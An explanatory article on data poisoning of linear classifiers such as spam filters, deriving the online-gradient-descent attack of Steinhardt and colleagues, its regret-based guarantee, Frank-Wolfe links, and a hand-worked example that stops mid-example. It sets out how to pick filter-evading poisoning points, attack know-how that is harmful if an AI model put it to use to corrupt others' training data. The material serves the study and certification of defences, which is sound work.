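# Choosing poisoned training points by online gradient descent, and what regret bounds guarantee about the attack

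## Poisoned training data and the idea of regret

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds chosen examples to a machine-learning system's training set, without changing its software, so that the trained model makes more mistakes or makes a particular mistake that the attacker wants. Many systems are vulnerable because they train on data from strangers. For example, a spam filter learns from its users' mail, and a malware detector learns from samples that anyone can submit. An attacker may need only a user account to get bad data into such a system.

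In one family of attacks, the attacker picks the example that the current model handles worst, updates the model, and repeats, choosing one example at a time. This is a case of online learning, which studies how to make predictions round after round against an opponent. A theorem from online learning limits how much weaker the resulting attack can be, under a particular measure of loss, than the strongest possible attack.

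### The game

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) describes poisoning as a game between an attacker and a learner. The game starts with n clean training points from a fixed source, such as ordinary mail. The attacker looks at them and adds εn poisoning points, where ε is the attacker's budget. With 1,000 clean points and ε = 0.03, the attacker may add 30. The learner then trains on the mixture. The attacker tries to make the resulting model's loss on fresh data from the clean source as high as possible.

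This attacker knows a great deal, including all the clean points and the training method. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) also give the attacker the test set. Few real attackers know this much. The usual justification for the assumption is that security should not rest on secrecy. It is also useful for judging a defence, since any defence that works against this attacker also works against a less informed one. However, the attacker can only add points, because changing or deleting existing ones would require a break-in.

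The attacker is also assumed to choose the labels of the added points, which is another generous assumption. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) pointed out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that the users of a spam filter decide what counts as spam, so a spammer controls the message but not its label.

Poisoning attacks have different goals. An indiscriminate attack (also called an "availability attack") raises the model's overall error, while an instance-targeted attack makes the model get one known input wrong. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, place subpopulation attacks between the two, since these raise the error on a defined group of inputs. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts untargeted poisoning with backdoor attacks, which make a model misbehave in a way the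 attacker has chosen while it still performs normally on clean data. The regret argument started with indiscriminate attacks, which are the focus here.

### A linear classifier and its loss

A toy spam filter counts two words, "free" and "meeting". The message x = (3, 0) contains "free" three times and "meeting" not at all. Each message has a label y, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. A linear classifier multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total, ⟨θ, x⟩, where θ is the list of weights. With θ = (0.5, −0.5), the message scores 1.5, so the classifier predicts spam.

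What people care about is the share of wrong predictions. That is an awkward thing to minimise, because it jumps when a point crosses the boundary and stays flat otherwise. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, therefore minimises the hinge loss:

ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩)

If the message above really is spam, its loss is 0. If it is legitimate, its loss is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. A spam message (2, 1) scores only 0.5, so it is classified correctly but by a small margin, and its loss is 0.5. Every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is never below the error rate. The average can be far above the error rate, because a few badly misclassified points can account for most of the total loss.

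The hinge loss is convex in θ. A function f is convex if, for any two points a and b and any λ between 0 and 1,

f(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≤ λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b),

or in words, the straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph. For the spam message (2, 1), the weights (0.5, −0.5) give a loss of 0.5 and the weights (1.5, −0.5) a loss of 0. Halfway between them, at (1, −0.5), the loss is 0, which is less than the average of 0.25. Sums of convex functions are convex, so the total training loss is too, and a convex function has no false valleys: a point that is lowest in its neighbourhood is lowest everywhere. Convexity also puts every tangent line below the graph. If g is the gradient of f at θ, then for every u

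f(u) ≥ f(θ) + ⟨g, u − θ⟩.

The proof of the regret bound depends on this inequality. The hinge loss has a kink where the margin y⟨θ, x⟩ equals 1, and g can be any slope between those on either side of it (a "subgradient").

### The feasible set

If a learner trains on everything it receives, an attacker can sometimes move the model arbitrarily far with a single extreme point. So before training, the learner runs an outlier filter, a rule that discards suspicious points. The points that would pass form the feasible set, F, and the attacker must choose poisoning points from F if they are to survive the filter.

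Steinhardt and colleagues use two filters. The sphere filter drops points that lie too far from the centre of their class. If the average spam message is (3, 0), the average legitimate one is (0, 3), and the allowed radius is 2, the filter drops a point (6, 0) labelled "spam", which lies 3 from its centre, but keeps (4, 1), which lies about 1.4 away. The slab filter measures a point's offset from its centre only along the direction between the two centres. It keeps x if |⟨x − μ, μ − μ′⟩| ≤ s, where μ is the centre of the point's own class and μ′ that of the other. With s = 4, it keeps (4, 1), for which the product is 1·3 + 1·(−3) = 0. The point (2, 1), also labelled "spam", is just as close to its centre but lies towards the legitimate mail, so its product is −6 and the slab filter drops it.

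### Two problems, one inside the other

Write D_c for the clean points, D_p for the poisoning points and L for the loss over a set of points. The attacker's problem is then

maximise L(θ̂; test data) over all D_p in F with εn points,

where θ̂ minimises L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p) over θ.

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it. The form above includes two simplifications by Koh and colleagues. It assumes that the filter removes no clean points, and it replaces the error rate with the convex loss.

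The inner problem is easy because it is ordinary convex training, but the outer problem is harder. A poisoning point affects the test loss only through the trained model, so in principle evaluating each candidate attack requires a training run. Although the training loss is convex in θ, the test loss need not be convex in the positions of the poisoning points. Mei and Zhu (2015) set out the bilevel form as a general framework in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* and note that such problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

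Early attacks used gradient ascent instead. Biggio and colleagues copied a point from one class, flipped its label, and moved it in small steps in whatever direction raised the SVM's hinge loss on a validation set, updating the SVM after each step. They stopped when the gain per step fell below a threshold. On pairs of handwritten digits, a single poisoning point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they show. The training sets had only 100 images and there was no filter, so these results show how fragile an undefended SVM can be but are weak evidence about a defended one. For larger attacks, they added points one at a time and left optimising them jointly to future work.

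Gradient ascent of this kind ends at a local maximum, where no small step increases the damage. With an SVM, this can happen when the moving point drifts into a region where it is correctly classified and lies strictly outside the margin. A training point there has no hinge loss and doesn't affect the model, so small moves change nothing, the gradient is zero and the ascent stops, however much damage the point could do elsewhere. Biggio and colleagues warn that this can happen when the starting point is badly placed.

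Mei and Zhu made this gradient-based search more systematic. They replaced the inner training problem with the equations that hold at its minimum (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions), used them to work out how the model shifts when the data shift, and took gradient steps on the data. One experiment altered the measurements of 1,600 wines until an SVM learned weights that made alcohol dominate its prediction of quality. This attack changed existing data, whereas the game above only allows adding points. Their paper describes the SVM attack as convex, which would have ruled out local optima worse than the global one, but Steinhardt and colleagues report in a footnote that Mei and Zhu have since told them this was incorrect.

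Steinhardt and colleagues also tested gradient ascent against their filters and found it clearly weaker than their own attack under the same rules. They write that it "seems to get stuck in local minima" (of the negated objective). "Seems" is fair, because the comparison shows that gradient ascent fell short of the best attack, but not whether it was stuck at a local optimum or needed more steps. Suya and colleagues say more bluntly that such attacks often end in bad local optima.

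Greedy selection, which chooses points one after another without revising earlier choices, has a guarantee in some special cases. In *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015), Mei and Zhu consider a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest training example, and an attacker who picks points from a fixed pool. Each added point changes the labels of nearby inputs. These regions overlap, so later points add less and less, and these diminishing returns guarantee that a greedy attacker achieves at least 1 − 1/√e, about 39%, of the best possible effect. The same argument does not apply to an SVM, because after retraining one poisoning point can change the effect of another.

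*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) still lists the computation needed to solve the bilevel problem as the main burden of most poisoning attacks, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses the poisoning of a digit classifier as a test case for faster approximate gradients. A global search would avoid getting stuck at local maxima but would require much more computation. The online-learning attack instead changes the objective to one with better mathematical properties.

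### Regret

The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) starts with a guessing game. In each round, a player guesses a number between 0 and 1, an opponent reveals their own number, and the player's loss is the square of the difference. The opponent may be malicious, and may even choose their number after hearing the guess.

Against such an opponent nobody can promise a small total loss. The opponent can always name whichever of 0 and 1 is further from the guess, and collect at least 0.25 a round. What a player can hope for is to do nearly as well as the best single number, held fixed for the whole game and picked with hindsight. Regret measures the shortfall. If θₜ is the choice in round t and fₜ the loss function of that round, then after T rounds

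Regret(T) = Σ fₜ(θₜ) − min over θ of Σ fₜ(θ).

A method is "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. A player can have low regret and still lose heavily. Against the opponent just described, for example, the fixed guess 0.5 also loses 0.25 every round. This case matters for poisoning because the attacker wants points that are bad for every model.

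### Online gradient descent and its bound

Online gradient descent is about the simplest method that works. After each round, take the gradient gₜ of that round's loss at the current choice and step against it:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ

Here η is the step size. If the step leaves the set of allowed choices, move to the nearest allowed one. Orabona credits this version to Zinkevich in 2003. (Refitting to all past rounds each time, known as follow-the-leader, is the obvious alternative, but on some sequences of convex losses its regret grows in proportion to T.)

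Here are four rounds of the guessing game with a first guess of 0.5 and η = 0.25. The gradient is twice the difference between the guess and the revealed number.

| Round | Guess | Number revealed | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.563 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.391 | −1.25 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 1 | 0.098 | −0.625 |

The player's total loss is 1.301. The best fixed guess is 0.75, the average of the revealed numbers, and its total loss would also have been 0.75. The regret is the difference, 0.551.

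The bound on regret comes from watching the distance to a fixed comparison point u. Expanding the square after one update gives

‖θₜ₊₁ − u‖² = ‖θₜ − u‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, θₜ − u⟩ + η²‖gₜ‖².

(Moving back into a convex allowed set can only bring θₜ₊₁ closer to u, so with that step the equals sign becomes ≤.) By the tangent inequality, fₜ(θₜ) − fₜ(u) is at most ⟨gₜ, θₜ − u⟩. Put this in and rearrange:

fₜ(θₜ) − fₜ(u) ≤ (‖θₜ − u‖² − ‖θₜ₊₁ − u‖²)/(2η) + (η/2)‖gₜ‖².

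Now add up all T rounds. Each distance appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and everything cancels except the first and the last. The last carries a minus sign, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. With D for the distance from the starting point to u, what remains is

Σ fₜ(θₜ) − Σ fₜ(u) ≤ D²/(2η) + (η/2)Σ‖gₜ‖².

When u is the best fixed choice, the left side is the regret. In the four rounds above, D is 0.25 and the squared gradients add up to 5.203, so the bound is 0.125 + 0.650 = 0.775, above the actual regret of 0.551. The proof doesn't depend on how the losses were chosen, so the bound holds even if an opponent picks each loss after seeing θₜ.

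The two terms pull against each other. Small steps make the first one large, because the method takes too long to leave its starting point; large steps make the second one large, because it overreacts to each round. If no gradient is longer than G, the bound is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2, and the step size η = D/(G√T) makes that as small as possible:

Regret(T) ≤ DG√T, and so Regret(T)/T ≤ DG/√T.

With D = G = 1, the average regret is at most 0.1 after 100 rounds and at most 0.01 after 10,000, so making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. Orabona shows that nobody can improve on this by more than a constant factor for convex losses in general. Particular losses allow better bounds, and in the guessing game regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. A player who does not know T in advance can shrink the steps over time. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*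 (2019) gives a bound of (3/2)DG√T for that case, where D is now the width of the whole allowed set.

For the hinge loss, the gradient is either zero or −yx, so its norm is never larger than that of the point x. A filter that keeps only points near their class centre therefore caps G. In the toy example, every spam point that passes the sphere filter has a norm of at most 5.

To build an attack, Steinhardt and colleagues make the model the guesser, and each new poisoning point sets the loss for one round, so T = εn. The attacker simulates every round in advance, and the victim then trains once, in the ordinary way, on the finished data set. If the regret is low, no fixed model, including the victim's, can have a much lower total loss over those rounds than the guesser did.

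## The alternating algorithm of 2017 and its guarantee

The bilevel problem is to find the poisoning points that do the most damage on fresh data. Steinhardt and colleagues instead look for the points that leave the learner with the highest training loss. An online learner can solve this second problem approximately and bound its error. Three steps connect the two problems, and two of them are approximations.

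### From test loss to the minimax loss

Write C(θ) for the clean loss of a model θ. The argument begins by putting C(θ) in place of the test loss, the model's average loss on fresh data. This approximation fails if the model overfits, and here overfitting can be deliberate. The attacker sees the clean points in advance and might steer the learner towards a model that fits those points but handles fresh ones badly. A bound for one fixed model would not rule this out, so Steinhardt and colleagues use a result by Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari that covers all models of limited size at once. If every allowed model has ‖θ‖ ≤ ρ and every point has ‖x‖ ≤ R, then with probability at least 1 − p the clean loss and the test loss of every allowed model differ by at most

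ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/p)/(2n))).

For n = 10,000 and p = 0.05 this is about 0.032ρR. With ρR = 1 the approximation is good, but with ρR = 10 the two losses may differ by 0.32. A learner can therefore guard against overfitting attacks by keeping ρ small, though making ρ too small also makes it fit ordinary data worse.

The next step is an inequality. Losses are never negative, so including the poisoning points can only raise the total, and C(θ) is at most the combined loss

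C(θ) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the poisoning points. The difference between the two is ε times the average loss on the poisoning points. It is small if the trained model ends up fitting them well.

The remaining approximation is to assume that the filter removes no clean points, so that the learner trains on all n of them plus whatever poisoning points get through. In fact, the filter removes some clean points along with the suspicious ones. Steinhardt and colleagues expect this to matter little as long as the filter is not too aggressive, but the threshold they give as an example removes 30% of the data, and their argument includes no measurement of how much that changes the trained model. Koh and colleagues, whose filters remove 5% of each class, point out that the assumption favours the learner, because an attacker might get the filter to throw out especially useful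 clean points. That would require a filter that depends on the poisoned data, because a fixed filter removes the same clean points whatever the attacker adds.

Put together, the steps read

highest test loss ≈ highest clean loss ≤ highest combined loss ≈ M,

where each "highest" is over all attacks within the budget, and the minimax loss is

M = max over D_p in F of { min over θ of [C(θ) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)] }.

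The inner minimum is there because the learner trains by minimising this quantity. The attacker can take all εn points from F without weakening the attack, since a point that the filter removes adds no loss.

If the approximations hold, a small M is good for the learner, because no attack within the budget can push the test loss above M. M also limits the error rate, which is never higher than the average hinge loss. A large M is harder to interpret. Suppose an attacker adds points that contradict the clean data, equal to 3% of its size, and the spam filter stays the same, with a loss of 1 on each added point. The combined loss rises by 0.03, but the filter sorts mail as well as before. The guarantee below is about combined loss, so an attack can be nearly optimal by that measure without causing many errors. A conference reviewer of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues considered the use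 of training loss in place of test loss its most important restrictive assumption, but an acceptable one. The reviewer also worried that readers might misunderstand the word "certificate", which has a stronger meaning in complexity theory.

### Why one worst point is enough

In the definition of M, the attacker moves first and the learner trains afterwards. Reversing the order gives an upper bound. Take any model θ. Whatever the attack, the lowest combined loss over all models is at most the combined loss of θ itself, so

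M ≤ max over D_p in F of [C(θ) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)].

The right-hand side is much easier to compute than M. With θ fixed, the poisoning points no longer affect one another through training. Each contributes its own loss, and the attacker does best by placing all εn of them on the feasible point with the highest loss. Together they have weight εn · (1/n) = ε, so the right-hand side equals

U(θ) = C(θ) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y).

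Every model gives an upper bound on M in this way, and the lowest bound is the most useful. U is convex in θ for any feasible set, even a discrete one, because a maximum of convex functions is convex.

For the hinge loss, the worst point is the one that minimizes y⟨θ, x⟩, which is linear in x. Finding it under the sphere and slab filters means solving a small quadratic program for each of the two labels. In the toy spam filter with θ = (0.5, −0.5), if we allow fractional word counts, the worst point that passes the sphere filter has a loss of 0.914. If the point must also pass the slab filter, the highest possible loss falls to 0.167.

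Copies of one point are the best attack on a fixed model, but the victim retrains. In the guessing game, the fixed guess 1 easily beats an opponent who always names 1, but every fixed guess has a large loss against an opponent who names 0 and 1 equally often. Another reviewer suggested that it might be better to run the algorithm until it converges and then submit the last point εn times, but the retrained model might fit those copies easily.

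The attack may not need many different poisoning points, though. Koh and colleagues prove that if the feasible set for each label is convex, two points, one per class, can produce any SVM that a larger set of poisoning points can. The proof allows fractional copies of a point.

### The algorithm line by line

Steinhardt and colleagues look for the lowest U(θ) with an online learner and keep the worst points it meets along the way. The inputs are the clean points, the feasible set, the budget ε, the radius ρ that limits the size of the model, and a step size η. The algorithm starts with the model θ₁ = 0, a running vector z = 0, a scale λ = 1/η and the upper bound U* = ∞. In each round t from 1 to εn, it does the following:

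1. Find the feasible point (xₜ, yₜ) with the highest loss under θₜ and add it to the attack.
2. Compute U(θₜ) = C(θₜ) + ε ℓ(θₜ; xₜ, yₜ). If this is lower than U*, store it as the new U*.
3. Compute the gradient gₜ = ∇C(θₜ) + ε ∇ℓ(θₜ; xₜ, yₜ).
4. Replace z with z − gₜ.
5. If λ is smaller than ‖z‖/ρ, raise it to ‖z‖/ρ. Then set θₜ₊₁ = z/λ.

At the end, the algorithm returns U* and the εn points.

The search in line 1 covers the whole feasible set, so the attack cannot get stuck near a badly chosen starting position, as gradient ascent on a point's position can. In the first round, the model's weights are all zero and its hinge loss is 1 on every point, so the search can return any feasible point, and U(θ₁) is 1 + ε. Line 2 adds almost no computation, because the search has already found the one quantity in U(θₜ) that is hard to compute.

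The last two lines are a form of online gradient descent. As long as λ stays at 1/η, the model is θₜ₊₁ = −η(g₁ + … + gₜ), the same result as taking plain gradient steps from zero. When such a step would make the model's norm exceed ρ, λ rises just enough to put the model back on the boundary. Since λ never falls, later gradients move the model less. The variable z stores the full sum of gradients, including any overshoot past the boundary, which plain online gradient descent discards. Steinhardt and colleagues describe the update as a variant of regularised dual averaging, which Lin Xiao published in 2010.

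### Why each point first gets the whole budget

Line 3 multiplies the gradient of a single point by ε, although that point will have a weight of only 1/n in the training set. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.03, the point's weight is 0.03 in the algorithm, 30 times its weight of 0.001 in the training set.

The larger weight comes from U. The loss function of round t is

fₜ(θ) = C(θ) + ε ℓ(θ; xₜ, yₜ),

which is the combined loss if all εn poisoning points were copies of (xₜ, yₜ). At θₜ this point is the worst one, so fₜ(θₜ) = U(θₜ), and gₜ is a gradient of U there. If each point had weight 1/n instead, the algorithm would be minimising the upper bound for an attacker with a single point.

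Averaging brings the weights back to the right size. For any fixed θ, the average of the T = εn round losses is

(1/T) Σ fₜ(θ) = C(θ) + (ε/(εn)) Σ ℓ(θ; xₜ, yₜ) = C(θ) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xₜ, yₜ).

This is the combined loss of θ on the clean points and the finished attack. In the example, each of the 30 rounds gives its poisoned point a weight of 0.03, so averaging over the rounds gives each point a weight of 0.001.

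### The proof that the gap is at most the average regret

Let θ̃ be the model that the learner gets by training on the clean points and the finished attack. Steinhardt and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that

combined loss of θ̃ ≤ M ≤ U*, and U* − combined loss of θ̃ ≤ Regret(T)/T, with T = εn.

The left-hand inequality holds because θ̃ minimizes the combined loss for one particular attack, and M is the largest such minimum over all attacks. M ≤ U* holds because U* is the value of U at one of the models, and U is never below M.

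The bound on the gap starts from the definition of regret, divided by T:

Regret(T)/T = (1/T) Σ fₜ(θₜ) − min over θ of (1/T) Σ fₜ(θ).

Replace fₜ(θₜ) with U(θₜ) in the first term. By the averaging calculation, the second term is the lowest combined loss that any model achieves on the finished data set, which is the combined loss of θ̃. So

Regret(T)/T = (1/T) Σ U(θₜ) − combined loss of θ̃.

An average is never below its smallest member, so the first term is at least U*. Therefore

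U* − combined loss of θ̃ ≤ Regret(T)/T,

which completes the proof. Since M lies between the two quantities on the left, the attack's combined loss is within the average regret of the strongest possible attack's, and U* is just as close to M from above.

The reviewer who suggested copying the last point at first doubted the lower bound, because the points come from the middle of a run that has not converged and so might have no fixed relation to M. After the authors' response, the reviewer accepted that convergence is not needed. Any set of εn feasible points gives a lower bound on M once the learner has trained on them until its loss is at the minimum. Low regret is needed only to make that bound close to M.

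### How fast the gap shrinks

For their update, Steinhardt and colleagues state the bound

Regret(T) ≤ ρ²/(2η) + Σ ‖gₜ‖²/(2λₜ),

where λₜ is the scale after round t. They leave out the proof. Because λₜ is never below 1/η, the right-hand side is at most the bound for plain online gradient descent with a starting distance of ρ. A step size proportional to 1/√T then gives an average regret that falls as 1/√T, whatever points the search returns.

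The average regret falls faster, as (log T)/T, if λₜ grows in proportion to t. If λₜ ≥ ct for some constant c and no gradient is longer than G, the sum is at most (G²/2c)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), which grows only as the logarithm of T, and η can stay fixed. This linear growth occurs when successive gradients point in roughly the same direction, so that z grows steadily and the model is held at the limit ‖θ‖ = ρ. If the gradients largely cancel, only the slower rate is certain. Steinhardt and colleagues write that λₜ grows linearly "in many instances", but do not say how to recognise one beforehand. *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (Wang, Abernethy and Levy, 2021) shows similarly that follow-the-leader with linear losses has logarithmic regret on a suitably round set, such as a ball, if the accumulated gradient stays away from zero.

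The guarantee depends on the number of poisoning points, not clean ones, and with a small budget the slower rate guarantees nothing useful. With ρ = R = 1, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.03, no gradient is longer than 1.03, so the average regret after 30 rounds is at most 1.03/√30, or about 0.19. But no point can have a hinge loss above 2 under these limits, so the poisoning points can contribute at most 0.06 to U. Reducing the bound to a tenth of that contribution, 0.006, would take about 29,500 rounds, which at 3% means a training set of nearly a million points.

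Anyone who has run the algorithm can compute the actual gap instead of relying on the bound, by training once on the finished data set and subtracting the combined loss from U*. The algorithm can also run for more than εn rounds to improve U*, but each point it finds then has a weight below 1/n, so the attacker must round these fractional weights to whole points.

### Non-convex losses and other filters

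A third reviewer asked whether the method would still give some idea of the risk, or become irrelevant, if the loss were non-convex or the filter didn't measure distances. The discussion in the published paper covers both points.

Steinhardt and colleagues concede that their upper bounds would no longer be valid for non-convex losses, though the method might still be a reasonable way to generate attacks. In the proof, the step from regret to gap works for any loss, but convexity is what makes low regret achievable and lets the learner find the minimum. M assumes that the learner does find it. A neural network may stop at a model with a much higher training loss than the best one, and, as Steinhardt and colleagues note, an attacker could choose points to make that happen. The damage could then exceed M, so even a correct upper bound on M would not guarantee a limit on the damage.

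Other filters are easier to handle, because the method needs only an efficient way to find the worst feasible point. For SVMs and logistic regression, this means optimising a linear function over F, which is often possible even when F is discrete, for example by dynamic programming. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest filtering text with a language model, or basing a filter on the covariance of the clean data.

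Suppose the search is imperfect but always returns a point whose loss is within κ of the maximum. Then fₜ(θₜ) is at least U(θₜ) − εκ, and the same proof gives a gap of at most Regret(T)/T + εκ. Someone who runs the search without knowing κ has an attack and a lower bound on M, but no upper bound. The proposition also fails for filters that are fitted to the poisoned data, because the feasible set then changes with the attack.

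The reviewer who had doubted the lower bound also warned against calling a classifier robust just because this attack fails to hurt it. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. A low U* is better evidence because, if the two approximations hold, it limits the damage from every attack in the feasible set, including ones nobody has found. But it covers only one combination of data set, filter, loss and type of model, and the reviewer noted that a different model might be harder to poison.

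### The same algorithm from the attacker's side

General results on games between two online learners offer a second way to analyze the algorithm, though none of them are about poisoning. In *Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games*, Abernethy, Lai and colleagues (2018) consider a payoff that is convex in one player's choice and concave in the other's. Each player chooses moves with an online learning method and averages them at the end. The two averages are then close to an equilibrium, with an error of at most the sum of the players' average regrets. A player who sees the opponent's move first and picks the best reply has no positive regret. The attacker is that player in the poisoning game, so only the learner's regret remains in the bound, as in Proposition 1. Because U is convex, its value at the average of the θₜ is also at most M plus the average regret.

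Averaging the attacker's moves means mixing points. Let π be a distribution over the feasible points, which gives each one a share of the budget, and define

Φ(π) = min over θ of [C(θ) + ε · (average of ℓ(θ; x, y) under π)].

When π gives equal shares to εn points, Φ(π) is the combined loss after the learner has retrained on them. Φ is concave because it is the minimum over θ of the expression in brackets, which is linear in the shares for any fixed θ. An attacker who adjusts the shares therefore can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. Gradient ascent on test loss lacks this guarantee. Φ need not be concave in the positions of the points, so an attacker who moves a single point can still get stuck. In the terminology of *Frank-Wolfe Algorithms for Saddle Point Problems* (Gidel, Jebara and Lacoste-Julien, 2016), U is the convex primal function of the game and Φ is the concave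 dual function.

The slope of Φ has a simple form. Let θ_π be the model that the learner gets by training against π, and move a small share γ of the budget from π as a whole to one point (x, y). Then

Φ(new π) ≤ Φ(π) + γε[ℓ(θ_π; x, y) − average loss under π],

where both losses are those of θ_π. The right-hand side is what the old model θ_π would score on the new mixture, and retraining can only lower that. If θ_π is the only minimiser, the two sides agree to first order in γ. So the attacker gains fastest, to first order, by moving budget to the point with the highest current loss.

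The Frank-Wolfe method, also known as the conditional gradient method, maximizes a concave function in this way. At each step it finds the point of the allowed set that maximizes the linear approximation at the current position, then moves part of the way there. Here the allowed set consists of all distributions over F, and a linear function on that set is highest when the whole budget is on a single data point. So each step retrains the model, finds the feasible point with the highest loss, and shifts some of the budget to it. If the new point gets a share of 1/t in round t, all the points end up with equal shares, and the method is the same as greedy selection with full retraining.

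Wang and colleagues prove the general form of this equivalence, that the Frank-Wolfe method is follow-the-leader playing against a best reply. Their version weights round t in proportion to t, so later points count for more, but an attacker who adds each point once has to use equal weights. Proposition 1 still applies, using the regret of follow-the-leader, which is low for strongly convex losses but not for all convex ones.

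The match with greedy selection is exact only if the points chosen so far always share the full budget. An attacker who keeps adding points to the training set gives each of them a weight of 1/n from the start. The poisoning points' total weight then grows from 1/n to ε during the run, so the attack on the early models is weaker than on the final one. Current loss is still the slope, but Proposition 1 no longer applies as stated.

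Steinhardt and colleagues' own algorithm takes gradient steps instead of retraining, and it is also related to the Frank-Wolfe (conditional gradient) method. *Duality between subgradient and conditional gradient methods* (2012) proves that for certain problems, including supervised learning with non-smooth losses, the subgradient method on the original problem is formally equivalent to a conditional gradient method on its dual. The survey *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) credits this result to Francis Bach and restates it for mirror descent, which generalises many subgradient methods. Neither work covers the adaptive scale λ.

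*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) applies the Frank-Wolfe method directly to poisoning and also optimises over distributions of poisoning points. It has a different objective, which is to find a distribution whose gradient cancels the clean data's gradient at a target model.

Looking at the shares also gives a simple formula for the gap. If θ̃ is the model trained on the finished attack, then

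U(θ̃) − combined loss of θ̃ = ε · (loss of the worst feasible point − average loss of the poisoning points),

because C(θ̃) appears in both terms and cancels. An attack therefore has the highest possible combined loss if, after retraining, no feasible point is worse than the poisoning points already are on average. Checking this takes one training run and one search.

### Current loss and the gain after retraining

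Greedy selection could score a candidate point in two ways. It could use the point's loss under the current model, or it could add the point, retrain and see how much the total training loss has risen. Write S for the current training set, V(S) for the lowest total loss on it, θ_S for the model that achieves this, and θ′ for the model after retraining with the new point. Then

ℓ(θ′; x, y) ≤ V(S with the new point) − V(S) ≤ ℓ(θ_S; x, y).

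The right-hand inequality holds because the learner could keep θ_S and accept the new point's loss. The left-hand one holds because θ′ has a total loss of at least V(S) on the old points, plus its loss on the new point. So the gain lies between the new point's loss after retraining and its loss before, and the loss before can be much larger than the gain.

A message labelled "spam" might contain a word that no other message contains. The current model may get it badly wrong, but if nothing limits the size of the weights, training can fix the error by adjusting the weight of that one word. No other prediction changes, so the attacker gains nothing. Another message might have a lower current loss but contradict hundreds of clean messages, so that the model cannot fit it without doing worse on them. Selection by current loss picks the first message, even though the second is the better choice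 for the attacker.

For a smooth loss, such as that of logistic regression, a second-order expansion gives the approximate size of the error:

gain ≈ ℓ(θ_S; x, y) − ½ gᵀH⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the new point's loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss on S. H grows with the number of training points, so the correction shrinks roughly as 1/n in directions that the clean data cover well. It stays large in directions that few clean points use, such as the weight of a rare word. Current loss should therefore be a good score when there are many clean points and few features, and a worse one when there are tens of thousands of words.

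Choosing the point that actually raises Φ the most would keep the Frank-Wolfe guarantee where Φ is smooth, because from the same position and with the same share, this raises Φ at least as much as the worst-point rule does. But it requires a training run for every candidate point, and the feasible set usually contains infinitely many.

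## A one-parameter example worked by hand

A one-parameter model lets us check every quantity in the guarantee by hand. In the example below, the attack reaches the highest possible combined loss, but whether it causes any errors depends on how the learner breaks a tie.

Each input is one number x, and the model predicts the sign of θx. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − yxθ) depends on a point only through the product m = yx, so it can be written as max(0, 1 − mθ). *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* folds the label into the input in the same way. Every clean point has m = 1, so x is 1 with label +1 or −1 with label −1. Any positive θ therefore classifies all the clean points correctly, and any negative θ misclassifies them all. The clean loss is 1 − θ for θ ≤ 1 and 0 for θ > 1.

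The filter admits any m from −5 to 5. For a positive θ the worst feasible point is m = −5, for a negative θ it is m = +5, and in both cases its loss is 1 + 5|θ|. The upper bound on the minimax loss M is then

U(θ) = max(0, 1 − θ) + ε(1 + 5|θ|).

### Thirty points against a hundred

With n = 100 and ε = 0.3, the attacker adds 30 points. The learner in the simulation starts at θ = 0 and runs plain online gradient descent with step size 0.1. The 2017 algorithm takes the same steps if its radius ρ is at least 0.2. Below θ = 1, the clean loss has slope −1. A point at m = −5, weighted by the full budget ε, adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, for a total gradient of 0.5, while a point at m = +5 subtracts 1.5, for a total of −2.5. At θ = 0 every feasible point has a loss of 1, and the attacker breaks the tie by choosing m = −5.

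| Round | θ | Worst m | Clean loss | Loss of worst point | U(θ) | Gradient | Next θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.300 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| 2 | −0.05 | +5 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.425 | −2.5 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −5 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.400 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.15 | −5 | 0.85 | 1.75 | 1.375 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | −5 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.350 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.05 | −5 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 1.325 | 0.5 | 0 |

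After six rounds θ is back at 0 and the cycle starts again. Thirty rounds make five cycles, which put 25 points at m = −5 and 5 at m = +5. Breaking the tie towards m = +5 instead would give the same split.

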